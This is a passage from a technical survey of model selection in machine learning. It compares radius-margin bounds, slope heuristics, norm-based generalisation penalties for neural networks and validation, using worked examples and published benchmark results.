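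They then used this insight to design a criterion for the linear-slack machine, (R² + 1/C)(‖w‖² + 2CΣξᵢ), which they call heuristic. With C fixed, it lowered the test error on the "image" data from 25.6 per cent under an earlier bound to 3.8 per cent, against a lowest available error of 1.9 per cent. On "banana" the error fell from 55.9 to 35.2 per cent, still more than three times the lowest available, so the criterion's minimum was still in the wrong place on that data set.

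### The cheap measures against cross-validation

Duan, Keerthi and Poo (2003), in *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, compared several criteria that avoid heavy computation with the kernel matrix. For squared slack, the radius–margin bound predicted the best settings very well. For linear slack, none of these criteria was uniformly as good as k-fold cross-validation. Joachims' ξα bound, which uses each example's α and slack, and generalised approximate cross-validation (GACV) were next best and did reasonably well. *On the Relation Between the GACV and Joachims' ξα Method*, by Wahba, Lin and colleagues, derives a form of the ξα method by the same approach as GACV.

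The largest test by Chung and colleagues used ijcnn1, a competition dataset with 49,990 training and 91,701 test examples. Minimising the radius–margin criteria over both C and the bandwidth gave test errors of 2.91 per cent for linear slack and 2.17 per cent for squared slack, compared with about 1.4 per cent for cross-validation. The linear-slack machine made about twice as many mistakes as the cross-validated one, although Chung and colleagues describe their results as "a little worse". It also needed roughly 17,000 support vectors instead of 3,370, which makes every prediction slower. But the search took about 26,000 seconds, much less than cross-validation.

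A later study, *Empirical comparison of cross-validation and internal metrics for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, compared five-fold cross-validation with methods including the radius–margin bound, ξα, GACV and the maximal discrepancy on 110 binary datasets. Cross-validation again made the best selections. A measure of the distance between the two classes came second and was the fastest to compute.

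### Finding the multiplier from a sudden collapse

If a penalty has the right shape but the wrong size, we can try to estimate the multiplier from the data. The slope heuristic does this without held-out examples, using the fact that selection fails abruptly when the penalty is too small. *Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) credits the heuristic to Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart.

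The effect is easiest to see in regression. Suppose we observe n numbers, each the sum of an unknown signal and noise with variance σ². The candidate of dimension D describes the data by the first D of n fixed, mutually perpendicular patterns, such as waves of rising frequency. We select the D that minimises

−(sum of squares explained by the D patterns) + κσ²D.

If there is no signal, each pattern still explains σ² of the noise on average, so the criterion is close to (κ − 1)σ²D. The rule therefore selects the largest model when κ is below 1 and the smallest when κ is above 1. Massart and Rivoirard (2025), in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*, prove for noise made of random plus and minus signs that the selected dimension drops suddenly at a critical κ, which tends to 1 as n grows. Birgé and Massart had proved the same for normally distributed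 noise, so the threshold does not depend on the noise being normal.

A penalty just above the threshold prevents severe overfitting but is still too small. Suppose a pattern has squared signal s. Leaving it out adds s to the true error, while including it adds σ² because we also fit its noise. We should include it when s > σ². Including it reduces the training error by s + σ² on average, so the criterion includes it when s + σ² > κσ². The two conditions agree when κ = 2, so the best penalty is about twice the minimal one.

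The noise variance is usually unknown, but it can be inferred from the threshold. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019) describes a procedure that selects a model for every multiplier from zero upwards, finds the multiplier at which the selected model's dimension makes its one large drop, and selects the final model with twice that multiplier. If the drop comes at 0.04 per dimension, the final penalty is 0.08 per dimension.

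This method is harder to apply to weight norms. For the three invented classifiers, the selected norm drops from 32 to 8 at c = 0.04 and from 8 to 2 at c = 0.64. Both drops are by a factor of four, so three candidates are too few to show which one is the jump. The choice matters, because doubling the lower threshold selects norm 8 and doubling the higher one selects norm 2. A finer list of norms might help. A more basic obstacle is that doubling is justified only if fitting noise raises the risk by as much as it lowers the training error. This is true of squared error in the example above, but it is not guaranteed for the ramp loss over norm balls. The theorems in both papers concern least-squares regression.

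### Choosing the multiplier on held-out examples

Cross-validation can also set the weight of a penalty. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, do this for a penalty on instability. For each fold, they measure how much the loss on each example changes when that fold is removed from the training data, average these changes over all n examples, and take the worst fold. Their rule minimises

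cross-validation error + λ · instability.

Cory-Wright and Gómez prove a bound on the test error that consists of these two terms plus corrections. The guarantee needs the corrections, but they are the same for every candidate and so do not affect the choice. The bound allows any λ of zero or more, and the λ that minimises it depends on the confidence level, which has no bearing on which candidate is best. Cory-Wright and Gómez therefore choose λ by an outer round of cross-validation. For each λ on a short list, they select a candidate without using one fold, test it on that fold, and repeat for all folds. The list includes zero, which gives ordinary cross-validation.

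Compared with ordinary cross-validation, this method reduced the average squared error on test data across 13 regression datasets by 5.6 per cent for sparse linear regression and 6.8 per cent for decision trees. In a simplified model of ridge regression with two candidates, the method provably helps when the signal is weak relative to the noise and hurts when the signal is strong. In simulations of that model, the gains reached about 6 per cent and the losses about 2 per cent.

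The same outer loop could set the multiplier c of a norm penalty. With ten values of the regularisation strength and five folds, the practitioner holds out each fold in turn, trains ten classifiers on the rest, uses each candidate c to select one of them, and compares the selections on the held-out fold. The practitioner then uses the held-out examples to choose among a few values of c rather than among the ten classifiers directly, which reduces the risk of choosing one that did well by chance. Trying another c requires no retraining, so the procedure takes fifty trainings. Ordinary cross-validation of the ten settings takes the same number, so the penalty is worth including only if it improves the choice.

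### What calibration does to the guarantee

Once c is below 1, the sum that SRM minimises is no longer an upper bound on the risk, so the total of 0.217 for the classifier with norm 8 is only useful for ranking. We can still get a guarantee by computing the original bound with the full penalty, because that bound holds for every classifier in every ball on the list, even if we tuned c on the same data. This gives 0.297 for norm 8, compared with 0.254 for the classifier that SRM would have chosen with the full penalty. The guarantee for the calibrated choice is therefore weaker by 0.043, whether its actual risk is higher or lower.

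The oracle inequality also weakens. If c multiplies the whole penalty and is at most 1, the earlier proof gives, for every candidate k,

L(ĥ) ≤ L(ĥₖ) + (1 + c)pₖ + (1 − c)p̂,

where p̂ is the full penalty of the selected candidate. At c = 1 the last term vanishes and the original inequality returns. At smaller c the guarantee depends on which candidate the rule happens to select, and a small c makes it easier to select one with a large norm and a large p̂.

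Calibration on held-out examples can replace the old guarantee with a new one. Cory-Wright and Gómez bound the test error of the final model by the outer cross-validation error plus two kinds of correction. The first grows with the logarithm of the number of weights tried, and there are usually far fewer weights than candidates. The second depends on how much the loss changes when a fold is removed and the whole procedure, including selection, is run again. If removing a fold often produces a very different model, this guarantee is weak too.

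## Penalties for neural networks and whether they rank networks correctly

A linear classifier multiplies its input by one vector of weights. A neural network multiplies it by several matrices in turn, with a simple non-linear step between them. With four layers, its score is

f(x) = W₄σ(W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x))),

where σ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers by zero. The number of layers is the depth d. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, and the largest number of units in any layer is the width h.

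For a linear classifier, the penalty was the weight norm times the input radius, divided by √n. For a network, the product of the layer norms takes the place of the single norm:

(factor for depth and width) × R × (norm of W₁ × norm of W₂ × …) / (γ√n),

where γ is the margin. The norms multiply because each layer can lengthen its input by a factor of up to its own norm, and the next layer can lengthen the result again. The published penalties differ in the norm they use and in the factor for depth and width.

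### The product of Frobenius norms

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) bounded the Rademacher complexity of networks with limited Frobenius norms by removing one layer at a time in the proof.

1. The last layer is linear. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its best agreement with random signs is its norm times the length of the signed sum of the previous layer's outputs.
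2. The contraction lemma removes the σ in front of that sum. However, the quantity is now a length, which is large whichever way the sum points, and allowing for both directions costs a factor of 2.
3. What remains is the same problem with one layer fewer. Repeating the steps leads back to the inputs, whose signed sum has a length of at most R√n on average.

The bound is about 2^d · RP/√n, where P is the product of the Frobenius norms. It does not depend explicitly on the width, but it doubles with every added layer if P stays fixed.

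Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, replaced the doubling by a much slower growth. They apply an exponential function to the signed sum before removing any layers and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then multiply inside the logarithm, where ln 2^d is only d · ln 2. A suitable scale for the exponential reduces this further, to the root of d:

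Rad ≤ RP · (√(2d ln 2) + 1) / √n.

With 20 layers, 2^d is about a million and √d is 4.5.

The penalty is still very large for ordinary networks. For a four-layer network with a Frobenius norm of 10 in each layer, R = 1, a margin of 1 and n = 50,000, the penalty without the constants is 10⁴ × √(4/50,000), or about 89, so the bound is vacuous. With the constants, and the factor of 2 that turns Rademacher complexity into a bound on the risk, it is 300. Reducing even the smaller figure to 1 would require 400 million examples or, with 50,000 examples, norms of about 3.25 in each layer.

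Improving the depth factor further does not help much here. Golowich and colleagues argue that depth should sometimes not matter, because a chain of one-unit layers computes nothing that a single ReLU unit cannot. They prove a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, in which √(ln(P/Γ)/√n) replaces √(d/n). Here Γ is a lower limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector). The new term shrinks more slowly than √(d/n) as n grows. If Γ is 10 in the example, the new term is smaller only for networks with more than about 1,500 layers. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a refinement that is never worse than the √d bound and often removes the depth factor. But for four layers that factor is only 2, and dividing 89 by 2 still leaves a vacuous bound.

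The main obstacle is the product of the layer norms, P. A better proof cannot remove it from the bound, because Golowich and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the class can be as large as a constant times RP/√n. They also point out that if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, P is at least 2^d, so the bound again grows exponentially with depth. However, the lower bound on the complexity applies to the whole class, not to the network that training returns.

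The product of the layer norms is also very sensitive to the size of the weights. Making every weight 10 per cent larger raises the product by 46 per cent with four layers and almost sevenfold with 20. Practitioners usually control the size of the weights through weight decay, the squared-norm penalty used for the text classifiers. If the squared weights sum to μ², the product is at most (μ/√d)^d. In the example μ is 20, so this bound is again 10⁴.

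### Rescaling and the margin

Halving every weight in the four-layer network divides its scores by 16 and changes none of its predictions. (If the units have thresholds, we must rescale those too.) The product of norms also falls by a factor of 16, so the penalty drops from 89 to 5.6. As with linear classifiers, the norm is informative only together with the margin.

Dividing by the margin solves this problem, because the margin falls by the same factor of 16 as the product. The linear bound from earlier carries over if the ramp loss now falls from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of γ. For two labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

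L(f) ≤ average ramp loss + 2RP(√(2d ln 2) + 1)/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

for every network whose product of norms is at most P. As before, we must fix P and γ in advance or choose them from a list that shares out δ. A single list of values of P/γ is enough, since dividing the last layer by γ turns a margin of γ into a margin of 1. We do not need separate lists for the layers either. Multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so any network with product P can have equal norms in all its layers.

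Leaving out the norms instead of the margin causes the opposite error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a penalty with the margin but no norms cannot give a valid bound, because scaling up the weights can make the margins as large as we like.

The training loss makes normalisation even more important. Most classifiers of this kind are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss can approach zero only if the scores, and with them the weights, grow without limit. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2017) conclude that the final norm mostly reflects how long training went on, so comparing the norms from different training methods is meaningless. They therefore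 divide the norm by a margin. With several classes, an example's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. They use the margin that all but a small share of the training examples exceed, because the smallest margin depends too much on a single example.

### Spectral norms

The Frobenius norm can greatly overstate how much a layer lengthens its input. A rotation in 100 dimensions lengthens nothing, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Golowich and colleagues give the bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 as

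R × (product of spectral norms) × ( r₁^(2/3) + r₂^(2/3) + … )^(3/2) / √n,

apart from constants and logarithms. For each layer, r is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows, divided by its spectral norm. The proof counts how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the class.

Suppose the first three layers of the example are rotations in 100 dimensions and the last is a single row of weights with Euclidean norm 10. All four Frobenius norms are 10, as before, but the product of the spectral norms is only 10. The values of r are 100, 100, 100 and 1, so the correction is about 530. The penalty is about 24, compared with 89.

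The Frobenius form is better if each layer responds to a single direction. If each matrix has one non-zero row, of length 10, its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal and every r is 1. The correction is then d^(3/2) = 8, compared with a depth factor of 2 in the Frobenius form. The spectral penalty is about 358.

Spectral norms also limit how much a large margin can help. No score can exceed R times the product of the layers' spectral norms, so the margin in the network of rotations is at most 10. Even if every example had this margin, the Frobenius penalty would be 8.9 and the spectral penalty 2.4, so both bounds would be vacuous. In general, the margin-normalised Frobenius penalty is at least √(d/n) times the product of the layers' ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm. Each ratio lies between 1 and √h. The Frobenius bound can therefore be informative only if most layers act mainly along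 a few directions.

### The path norm

The product of norms stays the same when a whole layer is rescaled, but it changes when only one unit is rescaled. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, where every weight is 1, the product of the Frobenius norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the product to 10.1.

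The path norm avoids this problem. To compute it, we multiply the squares of the weights along each path from an input to an output, add up the products for all paths, and take the square root. A path through the rescaled unit contains one weight multiplied by 10 and one divided by 10, so the norm stays at √2.

Copying units reduces the path norm. If 100 copies replace a unit, each with one hundredth of the original outgoing weight, the function is unchanged, but the sum of squares over the paths through that unit falls to 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100 of its value. The path norm takes the square root, so the contribution of these paths shrinks tenfold. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro use a similar construction to show that a wide network can fit any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm of this type. A bound based on the path norm must therefore contain the width. In the network of rotations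 the path norm is 10, but the width factor is √(100³) = 1,000, so the result is again 10,000. The product of Frobenius norms needs no width factor because copying a unit raises the norm of one layer and lowers that of the next. A version of the path norm that adds absolute values instead of squares doesn't need one either.

### Distance from initialisation

Training starts from random weights, which contain no information about the data but can account for most of the norm. A common initialisation gives each weight in a square layer of width h a variance of 2/h, so the layer starts with a Frobenius norm of about √(2h), which is 14 at width 100 and 141 at width 10,000. A penalty based on this norm therefore favours narrow networks before training begins.

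When we compute r for the spectral bound, we can subtract a fixed reference matrix from each layer. The initial weights can serve as the reference because they do not depend on the training examples. Suppose each row in the example's three square layers has moved by only 0.01, and the output layer started at zero. Then every r is 1, and the penalty falls from 24 to 0.36. The spectral norms are still computed from the full weights, so their product does not change.

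*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) objects that limiting this sum of lengths is a much stronger restriction than limiting the Frobenius norm. The difference grows with the size of the matrix. In the example, the sum of the row movements is 1, while their Frobenius norm is 0.1.

### Norms that grow with the sample

A penalty that shrinks like 1/√n for a fixed norm may not shrink in practice, because fitting more examples may require larger weights. If each of four layer norms grows like n^0.15, their product grows like n^0.6 and the penalty grows like n^0.1, so going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples raises the penalty by 26 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), found that norm-based bounds for trained networks increased with the size of the training set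 while the test error fell.

Nagarajan and Kolter also give examples in which every penalty derived from the largest gap in a class must fail. In one of them, each input has a signal part, which depends only on the label, and a noise part with very many dimensions. The classifier is linear, and its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the noise is almost perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights, so the signal determines the score and the prediction is correct. Reversing the noise in every training example gives a sample that was just as likely to occur as the original, but on this sample the stored noise pushes the score towards the wrong label. If the noise is stronger than the signal, the same classifier gets every example in the reversed sample wrong, although its risk is close to 0.

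If a penalty bounds the difference between risk and empirical risk in both directions, for every classifier that training is likely to return, then it must be close to 1, however we restrict the class. This argument applies to Rademacher penalties because the same quantity bounds the gap in both directions. It does not apply to a bound that only limits the risk from above, since the empirical risk in the example is larger than the risk. The argument also does not rule out using a two-sided penalty only for selection.

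### True labels against random labels

Even if these penalties are vacuous, they can be useful for ranking networks. In an encouraging early test in 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues trained copies of a VGG network, a type of image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on random labels, and all reached zero training error. Four norms, each divided by the margin, were always higher for the copies trained on random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples.

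A complexity measure should at least distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised random labels. But a practitioner usually has to choose among networks that all learned from the same true labels and differ only in their settings.

### Two thousand networks with different settings

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues varied seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimisation algorithm. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a dataset of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the results. They discarded the networks that did not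 reach this level, which were fewer than 5 per cent.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* uses Kendall's τ to compare more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. τ is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order and about 0 if the order is random. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

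A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that captured only depth, and was random among networks of equal depth, would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compute Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Only weight decay varies |
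|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.073 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.669 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.124 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.338 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.741 |

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when we disturb the weights. The version in the table scales the disturbance to the size of each weight.

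The spectral bound ordered only about 23 per cent of all pairs correctly, so choosing by it would have been much worse than choosing at random. This was mainly because the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps but larger spectral bounds. Similarly, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Jiang and colleagues tried the components of the spectral bound separately and used zero instead of the initial weights as the reference. This helped somewhat, but the correlation remained negative.

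The bound still contained information about the gap, because it ranked networks wrongly so consistently that the reversed ranking was useful. But no theorem supports the reversed ranking, and most of its information was about depth, which the practitioner already knows.

The path norm did much better, though its average also depended heavily on the depth column. Without that column, its average over the other six settings is 0.21, which corresponds to ranking about 60 per cent of pairs correctly.

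Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise, which helps to estimate how few validation images would match a penalty. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, τ was 0.438 and Ψ was 0.256. With 0.02, they were 0.714 and 0.487. For a network with an error rate of 20 per cent, the error measured on 64 validation images has a standard deviation of 0.05, and 400 images reduce it to 0.02. The path norm therefore ranked networks worse than about 64 images would over all pairs, and slightly better when only one setting varied. Real validation would do better than these figures suggest, because all candidates are tested on the same images and part of the noise cancels.

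### Averages can hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) builds on this study and argues that averages such as Ψ can conceal where a measure fails. It proposes judging a measure by its worst results as well as its average, because a measure that explains generalisation should work in every setting. In the table above, the distance from initialisation has the right sign when only depth varies and the wrong sign for every other setting. The norm of all weights has an average close to zero because moderate successes cancel a large failure on dropout.

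The relevant result for choosing among candidates is the one for the settings that vary between them. In the classical use of SRM, as with the ten text classifiers, only the regularisation strength varies. The counterpart for neural networks is weight decay, and an average over seven settings may be a poor guide to how well a penalty ranks networks that differ only in weight decay.

### A benchmark from 2026

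In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with three types of image classifier and 12,975 training runs on CIFAR-10. They measured the gap on ordinary test images and on images with added corruptions or small perturbations, a covariate shift because the inputs change while the task stays the same. The bounds in this section do not cover the altered images, which do not come from the training distribution.

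On ordinary test images, Nakai and colleagues found much weaker correlations than Jiang and colleagues did. The product of spectral norms had an average Ψ of −0.06, compared with −0.434 for Jiang and colleagues' spectral bound, and the distance from initialisation had an average of −0.13. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of stopping at a fixed loss, and they varied depth in only one of the three types.

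One of their measures tests the Frobenius penalty almost directly. They call it "path norm", but for these networks it is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so it ranks networks in the same order as the product of those norms. Its average Ψ on ordinary images was 0.14. The values by network type were 0.30, 0.19 and −0.08, so even the sign depended on the type of network.

The results are more favourable to SRM when only one setting varies. When only weight decay varied, the product of spectral norms had a correlation of 0.29 with the ordinary gap, which means it put about 65 per cent of pairs in the right order. This correlation was positive for all three types of network. When only the learning rate varied, the average correlation was −0.17. Changing the weight decay changes the norm directly, while changing the learning rate can change it for reasons unrelated to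 overfitting. On corrupted images, the correlation for weight decay was also negative, at −0.18.

Nakai and colleagues then divided the runs into candidate sets and used each measure to choose one network from each set. They chose the network with the lowest value, or the highest when the measure was accuracy. A regret of 0 means that the chosen network had the smallest gap on the altered images, and 1 means that it had the largest. The first column covers only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, and the second covers all networks.

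| Selection rule | Regret, well-trained networks | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from initialisation | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Accuracy on ordinary validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.435 | 0.153 |
| Norm of all weights, divided by margin | 0.550 | 0.354 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.624 | 0.334 |
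| Distance from initialisation | 0.753 | 0.590 |

Among the well-trained networks, all the norms did worse than a random choice, and dividing by the margin hardly helped. With all networks included, most of the norms beat a random choice, and the product of Frobenius norms also beat validation accuracy. That product was available for only 22 candidate sets, compared with 26 and 28 for the other rules in the two columns. Many of the sets share training runs, so their results are not fully independent.

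### A small gap is not a low test error

The second column probably makes norms look more successful than they are. A network that has barely trained has small weights and a small gap, because it does badly on training and test images alike. A rule that prefers small norms tends to choose such networks, which lowers its regret. Nakai and colleagues warn that minimising this gap can favour a network with lower accuracy on both sets of images, and that their results do not establish which rule gives the highest accuracy.

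A measure that perfectly ranks networks by the gap between their training and test errors can still rank a worse classifier first. Suppose one network has a training error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.32, while another has 0.01 and 0.12. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.11, so the measure ranks the first network higher, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes on new examples. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, its error is about 0.90 on any large sample, so its gap is close to zero.

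The problem is minor in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Nearly all their networks had a training accuracy above 99 per cent, so the gap was almost the same as the test error. The study's correlations are therefore a reasonable guide to ranking by test error, but only for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly.

SRM is designed to avoid the problem by adding the training error to the penalty, but this works only if the penalty is about the right size. If two networks have penalties of 89 and 60, training error can't make up the difference of 29, because an error rate lies between 0 and 1. The rule then selects the network with the smaller penalty. In the worked example with four layers, reducing every weight norm by 1 per cent at the same margin lowers the penalty by about 3.5, which is more than any possible increase in training error. A practitioner who wants the training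 error to affect the choice must first shrink the penalty, for instance with a multiplier chosen on held-out examples.

A measure that correlates well with the right quantity can still lead to a poor choice, because correlation counts all pairs of candidates, while selection depends only on which candidate comes first. In the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, adaptive sharpness had the highest τ with the gap on corrupted images, 0.35, but among well-trained networks, the networks it selected had a regret of 0.263 on those images. The sharpness measure in the table above had a lower τ, 0.28, but also a lower regret, 0.160.

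## Penalty or validation: theorems and a controlled experiment

Validation selection has an oracle inequality of its own, and no norm appears in it.

### The guarantee for validation

Suppose a practitioner has n labelled examples, holds out v of them and trains M candidates on the other n − v. Once training is over, the candidates are fixed, and the held-out examples are still independent draws from the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each candidate. If V(h) is the error of h on the held-out examples, the probability that V(h) and L(h) differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2vε²). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one candidate is at most M times as large. Setting this total equal to δ gives

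ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2v ).

Let ĥ be the candidate with the lowest validation error and h* the one with the lowest risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ V(ĥ) + ε ≤ V(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

With 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance 2ε is 0.098 for three candidates, 0.109 for ten and 0.146 for a thousand.

For SRM, the corresponding allowance is twice the penalty of the best candidate. In the earlier worked example, with 10,000 examples and classifiers of norm 2, 8 and 32, the allowance is 0.11, 0.36 or 1.32, depending on which of the three is best. If the practitioner holds out 1,000 of the 10,000 examples, validation's allowance is 0.098 in every case. But h* is then the best of three classifiers trained on 9,000 examples, and it may be worse than the best of three trained on 10,000.

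The validation bound can also be loose, especially when v is small, but ε is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one is chosen.

Hoeffding's inequality also ignores how similar the candidates are. Suppose two classifiers have error rates near 20 per cent and disagree on 1 per cent of inputs. With 1,000 held-out examples, each validation error has a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of at most 0.0032, because the classifiers make mostly the same mistakes. Bernstein's inequality accounts for the variance, and *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007) uses it to prove a sharper oracle inequality for validation. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that must withstand small changes to their inputs. If few inputs have two almost equally likely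 labels, a classifier with nearly the lowest possible risk disagrees with the ideal classifier on few inputs, so the difference between their errors has a small variance. The allowance can then shrink faster than 1/√v, at best almost as fast as 1/v.

These results concern a single split. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* proves bounds for k-fold cross-validation that hold under every distribution. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of the candidate classes and assume a separate sample for training the final classifier. The paper acknowledges that such pessimistic bounds may have no practical use. It also quotes a remark from the literature on penalties, which says it could seem disappointing that "a very crude method like hold-out is working so well".

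### A task with a known answer

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) compares validation with two penalty rules on an artificial task. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1. The true labelling divides this range into 100 intervals of equal width with alternating labels, and each training label is wrong with probability 0.2.

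The candidates come from nested classes. Class d contains every classifier that changes its label at most d times along the range, and Kearns and colleagues take d as its VC dimension. For each d, a fast algorithm finds the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Because this minimisation is exact, differences in the results come from the selection rules rather than imperfect training.

Because the true labelling is known, each classifier's error can be calculated exactly. Kearns and colleagues report a measure that excludes the noise, the share of the range on which a classifier disagrees with the true labelling. If that share is e, the classifier disagrees with a new noisy label with probability 0.2 + 0.6e, so both measures rank classifiers in the same order.

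Validation held out 10 per cent of the examples and returned a classifier trained on the other 90 per cent, whereas the penalty rules used all the examples for training.

### Vapnik's rule

Vapnik's rule, called guaranteed risk minimisation, is a form of SRM based on VC dimension. Kearns and colleagues used a version that selects the d with the smallest value of

L̂ + (d/n) · (1 + √(1 + L̂n/d)),

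where L̂ is the training error of the candidate from class d. The penalty is 2d/n when the training error is zero, and it grows roughly like √(L̂d/n) when the training error is much larger than d/n.

The original rule has d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) in place of d. Kearns and colleagues dropped the logarithmic factor because it made the rule uncompetitive, but the simplified rule is no longer a proven bound. Suppose there are 2,000 examples and the candidate with 100 label changes has a training error of 0.20. Its penalty is 0.16 without the factor and 0.55 with it, so the sum of error and penalty is 0.36 under the simplified rule and 0.75 under the original. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a training error of about 0.50 and no penalty, so the original rule chooses it over the better candidate.

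### Minimum description length

The other penalty comes from Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which selects the classifier that allows the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the classifier and a list of the examples it gets wrong. The compressed-length bounds discussed earlier count only the bits for the classifier and add the training error separately.

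For the interval task, describing the classifier means saying where among the n ordered examples its label changes. This takes about n·H(d/n) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. Listing the mistakes takes about n·H(L̂) bits. The rule therefore selects the d with the smallest value of

H(L̂) + H(d/n).

Kearns and colleagues point out that other encodings of the classifier might do better, so the results apply to one version of the principle.

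### Which rule won at which sample size

With up to about 1,000 examples, the description-length rule had the lowest error, sometimes by a wide margin, and Vapnik's rule had the highest. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, the order was reversed. Beyond that, the three methods performed similarly, with validation slightly behind. Validation was never the best method, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty rule and did much better than each penalty rule where that rule was weak.

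Vapnik's rule underfits small samples. With 500 examples, a candidate with 100 label changes has a penalty of at least 2 × 100/500 = 0.4, and in one run the sum of training error and penalty was smallest at about 40 changes. The selected number of changes rose slowly as the sample grew and reached 100 at about 1,500 examples.

The description-length rule overfits because describing a classifier that reproduces all the noise can take fewer bits than describing the right classifier and its mistakes. Two neighbouring examples from the same interval have different labels if exactly one label is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Reproducing every label therefore takes about 0.32n + 36 changes. The table applies the formula to this classifier and to one with 100 changes and a training error of 0.20.

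| Examples | Changes needed for zero training error | Bits per example, zero training error | Bits per example, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 196 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 1,316 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The rule selects the noisy classifier until the sample is large enough for the last column to be smaller. In the experiment this happened at about 2,500 examples, and until then the error stayed near the noise rate of 0.20. The switch came earlier than the table suggests, partly because the best classifier with 100 changes fits some of the noise and so has a training error below 0.20. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, the rule was still fitting the noise at 15,000 examples. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well.

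With 500 examples, neither penalty rule found the right number of changes, but the one that chose twice that number had the lower error. Arlot and Celisse call these two aims of model selection identification (finding the smallest class that contains the truth) and estimation (achieving low risk). They cite a proof that in regression no procedure can be optimal for both.

Kearns and colleagues also give a general bound for penalty rules that helps to explain the long period of overfitting. The bound contains a term of about

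2√( d̂ · ln(2en/d̂) / n ),

where d̂ is the selected complexity. This term shrinks only if the rule keeps d̂ small compared with n. While the description-length rule selects about 0.32n changes, the term stays above 1.9 however large the sample is.

### Halving the penalty

If Vapnik's penalty is too large for small samples, reducing it might help. Kearns and colleagues multiplied it by 0.5. The rule then added label changes sooner and had a lower error on small samples, but it overfit at larger sample sizes and needed considerably larger samples than the description-length rule to return to 100 changes. Replacing d by a fixed fraction of d gave similar results.

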